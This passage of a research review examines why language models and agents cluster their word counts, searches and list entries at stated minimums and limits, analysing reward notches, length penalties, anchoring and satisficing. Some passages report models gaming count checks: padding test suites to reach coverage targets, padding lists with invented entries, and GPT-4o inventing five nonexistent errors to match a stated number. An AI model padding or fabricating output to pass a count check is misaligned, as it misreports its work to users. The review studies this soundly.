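
Some developers set a minimum number of searches. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes the training of research agents, uses a system prompt that requires "at least 2-4 rounds of tool calls" unless the question is extremely simple. This threshold is hard to study because it could mean a minimum of two or four, and the agent decides which questions count as simple. This is only one example of how people phrase such instructions. To find out how agents respond, a researcher would need to compare the distribution of search rounds with and without the instruction.

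Bunching is also hard to interpret when the threshold is for test cases or code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. An agent told to reach at least 80% coverage could get there with tests that run the code without checking its output. A tight cluster just above 80% would therefore not show whether the agent had stopped useful work early or padded out a weak set of tests. A researcher could plant known bugs in the program and check whether the last few tests catch any.

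### What the extra units are worth

The extra work an agent does to reach a minimum may be worth less than the work it would have done anyway. In list extraction it often is, because any entry beyond the true number of items must be wrong or a repeat. For searches, a direct test would compare the results of the rounds added to reach a minimum with those of the earlier rounds. The available experiments instead extend the work in other ways, and their results depend heavily on whether anything is left to find.

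Further searches can make a right answer less likely when a source has failed for good. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang and colleagues took unprompted runs in which the agent had just judged five results in a row useless, and compared answering immediately with what the agent did. For the small models, immediate answers were right 15–17% of the time. The agents almost always continued, made about 2.5 more tool calls, and succeeded at most 7% of the time, largely because they ran out of actions without answering.

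When the source returned three bad results and then genuine ones, stating the budget raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14.7% to 32.7%. An agent that habitually searches until the deadline wastes effort if the source never recovers but benefits if the failure is temporary, so its search count alone can't show whether the later searches were padding.

Liu and colleagues also pushed agents with working tools to continue after proposing an answer, by reminding them of their unused budget and telling them to explore more sources. Accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. In a more elaborate system, which checked each answer and used any remaining budget on new attempts, accuracy was 18.7% when the agent stopped at its first verified answer and 24.6% when it continued. But this system also chose a new line of search when the old one had failed, so an agent that repeats similar queries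 to reach a quota might gain much less.

Comparisons between different products are even harder to interpret. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday questions, the systems that took more steps tended to score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86.2 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0 steps and scored 37.1%. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't imply that GLM-5.2 would score as high if told to take at least 86 steps.

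How an agent divides its effort can matter more than the total. *R³-Bench* (2026) describes one run in which DeepSeek-Chat had ten counted actions for six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem, failed to solve it and never tried the other five. A better allocation would have solved four problems with eight actions. This single case was chosen as an illustration, but it would look like perfect bunching at the limit on a chart of actions used.

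## What training rewards and length penalties predict

A pass/fail check on a count creates a notch, which is a jump in reward at the threshold. Notches in tax schedules produce spikes in the number of taxpayers near the threshold. Whether a notch in a training reward produces a similar spike in counts depends on what else is rewarded.

### How far a minimum can reach

Suppose that training gives an answer of n words the payoff

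$$U(n) = -\frac{(n-n_0)^2}{2k} - \lambda n + b\,\mathbf{1}[n \ge m].$$

Here n₀ is the length that maximizes quality. Quality falls on either side of n₀, slowly if k is large. A length penalty subtracts λ points per word, and the check adds b points once the answer reaches the minimum length m.

Without the check, the payoff is highest where its slope, −(n − n₀)/k − λ, is zero. That gives a best length of

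$$n_1 = n_0 - k\lambda.$$

If n₁ is at least m, the check changes nothing. If n₁ is below m, the cheapest way to pass is to write exactly m words, which costs (m − n₁)²/(2k) points and earns b. Stretching the answer is therefore worthwhile only if

$$m - n_1 \le \sqrt{2kb}.$$

With invented values of k = 1,000, b = 5 and m = 500, the minimum raises the best length for answers that would otherwise fall up to 100 words short of it. The table shows the best length without and with the minimum.

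| Best length on quality alone | No length penalty | Penalty of 0.1 per word |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 350 → 350 | 250 → 250 |
| 450 | 450 → 500 | 350 → 350 |
| 550 | 550 → 550 | 450 → 500 |
| 650 | 650 → 650 | 550 → 550 |

Without the length penalty, answers that would naturally run to 400–500 words bunch at the 500-word minimum. The penalty shifts that range to 500–600 words. An answer that is best at 550 words would meet the minimum without the penalty, but the penalty shortens it to 500, where the check keeps it from getting any shorter. With the penalty, an answer that is best at 450 words falls short of the minimum, because its best length drops to 350 and lengthening it to 500 would lose 11.25 points and gain only 5.

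This downward pull would be hard to see in a finished model. If the penalty applied to every training prompt, the model would also write 450 words when the prompt contained no number. Its natural amount would then be 450, and 500 would look like an ordinary binding minimum. Only a comparison with a copy trained without the penalty would reveal the pull. If stating a minimum made the same model's answers shorter than they are without a number, then either training penalised length more heavily on prompts that state a minimum, or the cause lies outside this payoff.

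The same argument applies in reverse to a word limit. Answers whose best length is up to 100 words over the limit bunch at it, and shorter answers don't change. A limit doesn't increase the payoff from lengthening a short answer, so the payoff can't explain why a generous limit of 1,000 words lengthened answers in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's experiment.

The reach also depends on how many other constraints the prompt contains. If the reward is the average of five checks, passing one adds a fifth as much reward as it would alone, so b falls from 5 to 1 and the reach falls from 100 words to about 45.

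### Why the check may need help

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of an answer in proportion to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where R is the reward. Suppose that six of eight answers to "at least 500 words" pass and two fail. Each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one −1.73. A 505-word answer and a 900-word answer receive the same push.

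If all eight pass, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The pass/fail reward therefore doesn't push a model that already writes 700–900 words towards 500, so on its own it predicts no bunching at a slack minimum.

Even a very small length penalty breaks the tie. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so if the rewards of eight passing answers differ only by the penalty, a penalty of 0.0001 per word favors the shorter answers exactly as strongly as a penalty of 0.1. Training would then shorten the answers until some began to fail the check or until the loss of quality outweighed the reduction in the penalty.

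### Why training should leave a margin

The payoff so far assumes that a model can hit exactly 500 words. Suppose instead that it aims for a words and misses by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, with density φ, the best aim satisfies

$$\frac{a-n_1}{k} = \frac{b}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{a-m}{\sigma}\right).$$

The left side is the cost of aiming one word higher, and the right side is the gain from passing more often. For an answer whose best length without the check is 450 words, the earlier values give:

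| Typical error (σ) | Best aim | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 510 | 97% |
| 10 words | 515 | 93% |
| 20 words | 518 | 81% |
| 30 words | 512 | 65% |
| 50 words | 489 | 41% |

A trained model should therefore aim slightly above a minimum. As its counting error grows, the best margin first grows and then shrinks, because a model that counts badly would have to write far too much to be sure of meeting the minimum. With an error of 50 words, the best aim is below the minimum.

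The table is reversed for an upper limit. With a limit of 500 words and an error of 20, the best target for an answer that would ideally be 550 words long is about 482. This is consistent with Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's data, in which average lengths fall slightly below tight limits, but other explanations are too.

With a target of 518 words and a counting error of 20, only about 45% of answers would fall between 500 and 524 words, so a narrow window starting at the 500-word minimum would miss more than half of the cluster. Counting error also means that a minimum lengthens answers even when it is slightly below the length that would be best without the check. If that length is 510 words, the best target with the check is 534.

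These are the lengths that would earn the most reward, and training may stop well short of them.

### Rewards that give partial credit

A pass/fail reward gives no guidance when every answer fails, which happens often with difficult instructions. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, replaced it with a reward that measures how badly an answer fails. If d is the distance from the permitted range and s is a number that sets the scale, a failed count earns

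$$g = e^{-3d/s}.$$

Any answer within the required range gets a reward of 1. For a minimum of 500 words, s is 500, so an answer of 450 words gets 0.74 and one of 499 gets 0.994. For a maximum of 500 words, s is 250, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 500, so an answer of 550 words gets 0.55. Missing by 50 words therefore lowers the reward more above a maximum than below a minimum.

When a prompt has several constraints, the reward is

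$$R = \frac{\text{number satisfied} + \text{average } g \text{ of the failures}}{\text{number of constraints}}.$$

Wen and colleagues designed the reward so that satisfying another constraint "guarantees a discrete reward leap", but the leap can be tiny. If the word count is the only failure, going from 499 words to 500 raises the reward's numerator by 0.006, and the notch is practically a kink. If another constraint has also failed, most of the notch remains. For example, if two of four constraints are satisfied and the other failed constraint earns 0.2, the 500th word raises the reward from 0.65 to 0.80.

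Partial credit should weaken bunching when the count is the only failure. In the earlier example, replacing the pass/fail reward of 5 points with 5g reduces the reach of the minimum from 100 words to 30. An answer that is best at 450 words would grow to only 476, because the last 24 words would lower quality by more than they add in credit. A safety margin would also matter much less, since 499 words would score almost as well as 500.

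In practice, partial credit improved compliance. Wen and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with three versions of the reward and report the share of constraints that each satisfied. These figures are for the four-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Minimums and limits | Exact values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7% | 26.8% | 27.9% |
| Pays only if every constraint passes | 63.9% | 34.8% | 38.0% |
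| Average of pass/fail checks | 67.6% | 41.8% | 44.8% |
| Partial credit | 72.9% | 47.2% | 50.6% |

Partial credit likely helped because far fewer pairs of answers in a group had identical rewards, which gave training more to learn from. That benefit evidently outweighed the weaker incentive to cover the last few words. The table can't show whether partial credit changed the bunching, because it covers counts of every kind, from sentences to list items, and Wen and colleagues don't report how far past a threshold the answers went.

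### Learning limits from pairs of answers

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to respect length limits using pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They added the sentence "Answer the following instruction using N words or less" to each prompt and changed the preference where the limit required it. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

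Each original pair of answers yielded two new pairs, each with a word limit. In the first, the limit was ten words above the length of the longer answer, so both answers complied and the original preference was kept. In the second, the limit was a random number between the two lengths, so the shorter answer was marked as preferred even if people had preferred the longer one.

This procedure may have taught the models to stop about ten words short of the limit. In the new pairs with the higher limit, the longer answer was always exactly ten words under it. People had preferred the longer answer in 1,894 of the pairs and the shorter one in 1,083, so an answer of that length won more often than it lost. In the paper's example, one trained model answered a question about handwriting under limits of 20, 40 and 80 words. Its answers were 12, 31 and 70 words long, or eight, nine and ten words under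 the limit. These lengths fit such a habit, but three answers to one question are weak evidence.

The training improved compliance. On 802 prompts, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters exceeded the limit in 65.8% of answers after ordinary preference training, but in only 7.1% after this training. For the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, violations fell from 7.1% to 3.1% while the average answer grew from 143 words to 161. The model may have learned to stop more precisely just below the limit, which would produce longer answers with fewer violations. An average can't confirm that, and Yuan and colleagues plot individual lengths only for models without this training. They also left "at least" instructions for future work.

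### Rewards for hitting a number of tokens

Models that reason at length before answering can use thousands of tokens, so researchers have trained some of them to keep to a stated budget. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for N tokens" to mathematics problems, with N anywhere from 100 to 4,000. Their exact-length reward was

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|N-n|,$$

so an answer lost 0.03 points for being 100 tokens too long or too short. This reward has its peak at the stated number and pays for padding whenever a problem needs fewer tokens. A model trained on it should bunch at the number, since it has learned to treat that number as a target.

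The average length on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the target, but overly long and overly short answers cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, or about 190 tokens for a target of 1,024. Further training reduced it to 10%, so lengths clustered much more tightly around the target, while the average error stayed at about 3%.

For a version that should respect a maximum, Aggarwal and Welleck used

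$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(N-n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

where "clip" keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, one that is 500 tokens shorter earns 0.65 and one that is 500 tokens longer earns 0.35. The reward has neither a jump nor a change of slope at the limit, so it gives no reason to bunch there. They chose a gradual penalty because GRPO needs differences between answers to learn from, and because a correct answer slightly over the limit should still beat a wrong one.

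Developers can also combine the exact-length and maximum-length rewards. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, describes adding "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompts, then training for about 300 steps on the exact-length reward and about 100 on the maximum-length one. If the wording was the same throughout, most of this training rewarded the model for using all N tokens, even though the prompt called N a maximum. That is a direct way to teach a model to treat a limit as a target even when it needs fewer tokens. But this training applied to reasoning tokens, and the habit might not carry over to the number of words in an answer or the number of searches.

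### Length penalties in published recipes

Most length penalties depend on a number in the training code that doesn't appear in the prompt. These penalties can shorten answers in general, and so supply the λ in the payoff, but they can't by themselves make answers bunch at a user's 500-word threshold.

A common version, like the one in *FrogNano*, starts only after a free allowance. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, borrows one from DAPO, a reinforcement learning recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025:

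$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0, & n \le L, \\ -(n-L)/T, & L < n \le L+T, \\ -1, & n > L+T. \end{cases}$$

The penalty starts when an output exceeds the allowance, L, and grows over a zone of width T. This creates a kink at L, so outputs could bunch there, whatever the prompt requests. The search agent's recipe multiplies the penalty by 0.05, so even the longest outputs lose only 0.05 points.

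Other methods code a notch into the reward. *HMPO* (2026) rewards a correct answer more than a wrong one only if it is shorter than a budget that adapts during training. Below the budget, shorter correct answers get more reward, so the method needn't produce a spike in lengths just under it.

*LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the length penalty during training to keep the average answer length near a chosen budget. In runs with budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average quickly fell below the budget and then stayed close to it, though individual answers may have varied widely.

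A hard ceiling can also discourage long answers without a per-token penalty. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model several problems and one shared budget, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems. Using more tokens carries no penalty until the budget runs out, after which unfinished problems receive no reward. The follow-up, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), calculates the loss from a wasted token as the chance of solving whatever problem it crowds out. If every problem fits, shortening the answers further brings no gain, whereas a per-token penalty would keep pushing the length down.

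Developers have reason to keep length penalties mild. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested a length penalty at different strengths. The strongest setting made answers much shorter, but the model improved little over its starting point. The paper recommends a setting a third as strong.

The effect of a length penalty also depends on which text it covers. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes a method from NVIDIA that adjusts the reward separately for the length of the reasoning and of the final answer. A user's minimum normally applies only to the final answer, and Wen and colleagues check only that part. If the penalty covers only the reasoning, λ is zero for the text that must reach 500 words, and the penalty no longer pushes its length down as in the first example.

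Published accounts of large models give an incomplete picture of how length penalties are currently used. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a length penalty among its methods for making a model reason more briefly. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), which covers the company's newer model, mentions training at several levels of reasoning effort but does not specify whether a length penalty produced them. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an article on the full report, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each of three effort levels in each of three domains, and then combined them into one model. Kimi's *use reasoning effort* page says users choose between "low", "high" and "max", so this control contains no number at which reasoning could bunch.

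*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes pass/fail rewards for mathematics, science and code. For general requests, it describes rewards that combine rules with scores from other models and treat failure to follow instructions as a basic error. Its descriptions of these two stages mention no length penalty, but they do mention that the developers added answers by human experts because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. Current training therefore contains the ingredients of the notch, but nobody outside the companies can assign values to b and λ.

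### Learning length from examples

Before training by reward, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers. A rival explanation is therefore that a model writes answers of a certain length because its examples had that length. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation when all eight models it tried stopped at around 2,000 words, even if the prompt asked for 10,000.

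LongWriter trained several copies of GLM-4-9B on a set of 180,000 examples, removing answers above a different length for each copy. It then asked each copy for articles of 500 to 4,000 words.

| Longest example allowed | Share of examples kept | Longest output, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | 1,800 words |

Removing long examples that made up less than 2% of the total halved the longest output. The small reduction in the number of examples can hardly explain that drop. When Bai and colleagues instead added 6,000 long examples, the models could write more than 10,000 words.

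The experiment shows that examples can set a ceiling. A spike at that ceiling would stay in place when the stated number changed, whereas a spike caused by a check on the stated number would move with it. GPT-4o seems to have hit such a ceiling in *LIFEBENCH*, where it wrote about 1,400 words for every long minimum.

Training examples could also cause the second kind. If most training answers to "at least 500 words" were slightly over 500 words long, a model could learn to do the same without being rewarded for it. Bai and colleagues varied the length of the answers but not how closely those lengths matched the numbers in the prompts, so their experiment doesn't rule this out.

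### Lengths after training

Aggarwal and Welleck plot the distribution of a trained model's output lengths at four requested lengths, and Bai and colleagues plot each answer's length against the requested one. Both plots show how closely a model can match a requested length, but neither compares responses to a prompt that sets a minimum with responses to the same prompt without a number. The published results for the other trained models are mainly compliance rates and averages.

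No study seems to have trained copies of one model with different rewards for meeting a stated minimum and then measured how their answers bunch. An experiment could train three copies on the same examples and prompts, giving one a pass/fail reward, another partial credit, and the third a pass/fail reward with a length penalty. Researchers could then test each copy with and without a stated minimum, using some minimums that are binding for that copy and some that are slack.

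If models bunch because the reward jumps at the minimum, a larger reward for passing should lead them to extend answers that would otherwise have fallen further short, and partial credit should have the opposite effect. The model trained with a length penalty should bunch on tasks where the copy trained without one would have met the minimum anyway. If the models are instead copying their training examples, changing the reward should make little difference, but changing how closely the examples match their stated minimums should move the spike.

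## Satisficing, anchoring and miscounting as explanations

A model might also cluster at a stated number without having been rewarded for the count. People do this for several reasons other than a payment at the threshold, and some of them could apply to models. These explanations differ most in what they predict about slack thresholds, where obedience can't explain a change.

### Stopping at "good enough"

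Someone who stops looking at apartments once they find one that will do, instead of holding out for the best, is satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses that example to introduce the idea, which comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Simon called the standard an aspiration level. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) writes it as a payoff. If x is how good an option is and x₀ is the aspiration level, then

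$$u(x) = \begin{cases} 1, & x > x_0, \\ 0, & x \le x_0. \end{cases}$$

A satisficer's standard is almost the same as the pass/fail reward for a minimum word count. But the reward changes the model during training, whereas a satisficer checks its work against the standard as it goes and stops once the work is good enough.

It isn't obvious what a language model's aspiration level would be. If the standard is quality, a minimum of 500 words should make no difference to an answer that becomes good enough at 700. If the stated number replaces that standard, the model should stop soon after word 500. Only this second version predicts bunching at a slack minimum. The economist Reinhard Selten described how people adjust their aspiration levels, but *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) quotes his admission that the theory leaves open where the first level comes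 from.

The best evidence on whether models treat a stated count as the standard to meet comes from list extraction, where they showed little sign of stopping early. Barali and Paudel found that when documents already held enough items, stating a minimum changed the share of true items left out by only 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.3 to +0.8).

No study seems to have directly tested whether a language model stops because its work has met a standard of quality. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a broken search tool comes closest. Their three small models answered more readily once a search had found something useful. An agent that searches until it has enough evidence would behave this way. It would also search until the deadline when the tool never works, because it could never meet its standard. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies a simple learning model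 in which exploration also fails to settle when the aspiration level is too high.

But an agent that weighed the value of each further search would do the same, since one useful result makes the next search less valuable. To tell the two apart, experimenters would have to keep further searches worthwhile after the agent had found enough, and see whether it stopped anyway.

The programmer can also set the standard, instead of the model. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 agents that students wrote for two economic tasks. No agent calculated the exact optimum, and judges found that about three quarters followed rules like Selten's, which include stopping at a satisfactory option. Some agents that considered only price bought below a round number such as 800, when the best cutoff was 789.20. A modern agent that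 stops abruptly at a number may be following a similar rule in the software around the model.

### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring means being drawn towards a number because it was mentioned. The cleanest test uses a number unrelated to the question. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) gave four small models 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical answer options. Before each question came a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a low or a high number. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the digits, so any difference came from the number and not from the extra sentence. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of options.

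| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.3% | +2.3% |

The models without "Instruct" in their names are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Their answers shifted too, so anchoring doesn't depend on being rewarded for obeying numbers.

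Larger models seem to be less susceptible. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, also used slot machines and similar distractions. The irrelevant number changed answers on 61% of questions for a model with half a billion parameters, 13% for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode. They counted any statistically significant change of more than 20% in either direction, so these figures may include answers that moved away from the number. Numbers tied to the question had more influence. For example, a model was asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then had to estimate how many there are. On such questions, GPT-4o showed anchoring 37% of the time and Qwen3-235B 33%.

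*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models with anchors of 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the anchors either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. The anchoring index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the two estimates are as far apart as the anchors, on a logarithmic scale. When the prompt attributed the anchors to a random-number generator, Qwen3-8B scored 0.946. If the true value were 300, that would correspond to estimates of about 205 and 440 after anchors of 200 and 450. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.039, which would correspond to estimates of about 295 and 305. The estimates from GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also moved little, although preliminary tests had shown that GPT-6.1 could already recall many of the answers.

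How closely a model follows an anchor depends heavily on whether it knows the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b ignored anchors completely on real facts and followed them almost completely on invented quantities, such as figures for made-up commodities. Bose points out that using the only number available may be rational. The right length for an essay on heat pumps is more like an invented quantity than a fact, so a model that resists anchors on factual questions might still follow them when it decides how much to write.

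Other results warn against quoting any single figure as the size of the effect:

- *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning didn't reduce anchoring at all. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt lowered their bias score by 0.015, but with only five questions this could have been chance.
- *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) put an irrelevant dice total before a shoplifting case, and the average sentence from a decision model called Jev changed with the total.
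- Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring test on nine models in 2,430 reasonable ways. The index ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Human results typically fall between 0.3 and 0.6.

These experiments measured estimates, not amounts of work. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, came closer by asking models to list the errors in 123 short passages. The prompt stated a number of errors that was either two too low or two too high. Two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3–3.7 more errors when given the higher number, while the counts from two Gemini models changed by only about 0.2. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no number, but when the stated number was two too high, it reported exactly that number on all 123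 passages. In one case, GPT-4o was told there were six errors and listed one real error and five that did not exist.

This is very tight clustering at a number phrased as a fact rather than a requirement. But the number was relevant, since a user who says a text has six errors presumably has some reason to think so. Yang notes that the design can't separate anchoring from imitating or obeying the prompt.

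### What "up to 1,000 words" suggests

People routinely infer more from a request than its literal meaning. In the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, listeners assume that speakers are cooperative and will give about as much information as the listener needs. Someone who wants 200 words has little reason to mention 1,000, so a writer can reasonably take "up to 1,000 words" as a sign that the person wants a long answer.

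Suppose that half of the people who ask about heat pumps want 300 words and half want 800, and that 10% of the first group and 40% of the second would add "up to 1,000 words". The average length wanted across both groups is 550 words. Among people who state the limit, four out of five want 800 words, and the average is 700. A writer who knows this should write more when the limit is stated, even though neither group wants as many as 1,000 words, and should still stop far below the limit.

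A person who wants 2,000 words is unlikely to ask for "at least 300", so a low minimum suggests that an answer not much longer than that would be welcome. This hint could shorten answers even without a length penalty or a desire to save effort.

The conversational account fits Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's results with generous limits fairly well, since every model wrote more under a 1,000-word limit and most never came near it. The extra words also seem to have added some content. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan checked each answer against a standard list of arguments for and against the proposal. For six of the seven models that wrote answers of both lengths, answers of 500–700 words included a larger share of these arguments than answers of 300–500 words, by 1 to 9 percentage points.

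List extraction gives further support. When Barali and Paudel kept the minimum of k in the schema but added "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones", the average list became 0.77 entries shorter than with no number. The prompt now stated k twice, so if merely seeing k had caused the padding, the new line should not have removed it. However, Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B and two DeepSeek models, which ran on hosted services, still listed 0.30–0.53 more entries with the added line than they did without a number.

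### Copying people who write to a word count

Some of the text that language models learn from was written to a word count. Teachers set minimums largely because many students would otherwise write less, so the resulting essays probably cluster just above the minimum. A model that had learned from such essays might copy this pattern even when it would have written more than the minimum anyway. Given a prompt that says "at least 500" words, it might end just past 500 when it would otherwise have written 700.

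Texts written under a limit vary more in how close they come to it. Applicants and scientists tend to fill the space a form or abstract allows, whereas a school limit is sometimes far above what the assignment needs. If models imitate such texts, their response to "at most 500 words" should depend on the kind of text they are writing, and a grant application should end closer to the limit than an answer to a homework question.

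Ordinary human writing may not have much influence here. Published texts rarely come with the instructions their writers received, so a model would see few essays alongside the word counts they were assigned. The examples developers choose for later training pair instructions with answers much more directly, and Bai and colleagues showed that the lengths of these examples can cap the length of a model's output. Imitation also does not easily explain agents' behavior. Few people have written under a limit on tool calls, yet small models' answers clustered at such limits.

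A base model would make a good test because it was trained on human text but not with the later rewards. Researchers could give it school assignments with and without a minimum length and compare where the essays end. Measuring where students' own essays end would be just as useful, since the prediction currently depends on an assumption about them.

### How miscounting hides a target

Miscounting can't make answers cluster at a number, but it can hide clustering that has another cause. The table assumes a model that always aims for the middle of a window from 500 to 524 words and whose errors follow a normal distribution. The second row uses the average miss that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured for o3-mini when they asked for exactly 512 words, and the third uses GPT-4o's. The last column assumes that 4% of answers would fall in the window if the prompt contained no number.

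| Average miss | Share of answers in the window | Excess mass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 95% | 91 points |
| 31 words | 25% | 21 points |
| 100 words | 8% | 4 points |

All three models have the same aim. With 1,000 answers per condition, the excess in the last row is only about twice its likely standard error, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model wasn't aiming at anything.

Researchers could exploit a pattern in these errors. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) asked three small models to estimate the length of their own text and found that errors grew with length. The Qwen3 models that estimated length more accurately also tended to write closer to the requested length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct estimated words better than tokens and kept to word limits better than token limits. If that model aims at thresholds in both units, its spike should be sharper when the threshold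 is in words.

For short lists, miscounting is an unlikely explanation. Barali and Paudel searched Qwen3.5-9B's text for phrases indicating that the document contained too few items. With the model's reasoning switched on, such phrases appeared before the padding in 88–89% of padded lists.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen if each explanation were the only cause. "Satisficing" here means the version in which the stated number becomes the standard. The length penalty is one a developer applies to all training prompts.

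| Explanation | Slack minimum | Slack limit | Irrelevant number | Non-round number | Added length penalty | Counting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training incentives | little change | little change | no effect | same as a round one | shorter answers, more of them stopping at minimums | sharper spike |
| Satisficing | answers shorten to just past it | no change | no effect | same as a round one | little change at minimums | sharper spike |
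| Anchoring | answers shorten towards it | answers lengthen towards it | amounts move towards it | same as a round one | shorter answers, same pull | little change |
| Conversational inference | answers shorten, but may stay well above it | answers lengthen, but may stay well below it | no effect | weaker hint, because it sounds like a strict rule | shorter answers, same hint | little change |
| Imitation | answers shorten to just past it | depends on the kind of text | no effect | weaker, because people rarely use such numbers | shorter answers, less like human ones | unclear |
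| Miscounting | no change | no change | no effect | same as a round one | shorter answers | smaller errors, but no spike |

The row for training incentives follows from the payoff for a count. Under that payoff, a model that already passes a check has no incentive to change.

Slack limits, which are above the length a model would otherwise write, provide the most evidence. Anchoring and conversational inference predict the longer answers under Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's 1,000-word limit, and imitation might, but training incentives, satisficing and miscounting don't. Other results suggest that the effect isn't universal. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists ways of wording a word limit that fail to constrain GPT-5, and reports that high limits, such as 100 or 200 words, often produce answers much like unconstrained ones. By contrast,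 *From Long to Short* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer solutions to mathematics problems as the permitted number of steps rose, but some of those limits may have been low enough to constrain it.

Anchoring doesn't explain two other results well. A number that only attracts answers should never pull them past itself, but a 200-word limit took Gemma 4 31B's average well below 200 and lowered Grok 4's, which was already under 200, even further. Barali and Paudel looked at documents for which a model produced exactly the right list when given no number. On these documents, the model padded 35.2% of its lists when the schema gave k as a minimum and 5.0% when it gave the same k as a maximum. Anchoring predicts the same pull in both cases. It could still add to other influences, but it can't be the main reason for both patterns.

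Few studies have tested slack minimums. In list extraction they barely shortened the lists, which is evidence against satisficing and anchoring. This result is only weak evidence about conversational inference or imitation, because a request to list every item makes clear how many are wanted. An essay has no such natural end, and nobody seems to have compared essays written with and without a slack minimum.

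There is little other evidence for telling these explanations apart. Irrelevant numbers shift models' estimates, especially in small models, but the experiments that showed this didn't measure how much the models wrote. No study has compared bunching at round and non-round thresholds, or in models trained identically except for a length penalty. Nor has any study given a model a word counter to see whether miscounting was hiding a spike at the threshold.

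Every explanation in the table except miscounting predicts that short answers will grow towards a binding minimum, so this growth, including the sixfold rise in lists with exactly k entries, can't separate those explanations. It is also hard to tell a model that learned to save words through a length penalty from one that treats the minimum as good enough, because both would stop just past the minimum.

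Conversational inference and imitation are even harder to tell apart, because the people whose writing a model imitates also made inferences from what their teachers and editors asked for. Jhang's two descriptions of the same number suggest a partial test. A prompt could explain that the 1,000-word limit reflects the size of a form, not the length wanted. If answers then returned to their natural length, that would rule out anchoring as the cause of the lengthening. But a model that imitated a sensible writer well enough would also return to that length, so the test would not separate inference from imitation.

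## How to phrase quantitative requirements

People who write instructions usually can't know which of these explanations applies to the model they are instructing. They can only choose the number, the words around it and the software that checks it. The most useful evidence for that choice comes from experiments that vary the wording while keeping the task and the number fixed.

### One number in several sentences

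The nine-model test by Zhan and colleagues put the same exact length requirement in four forms.

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

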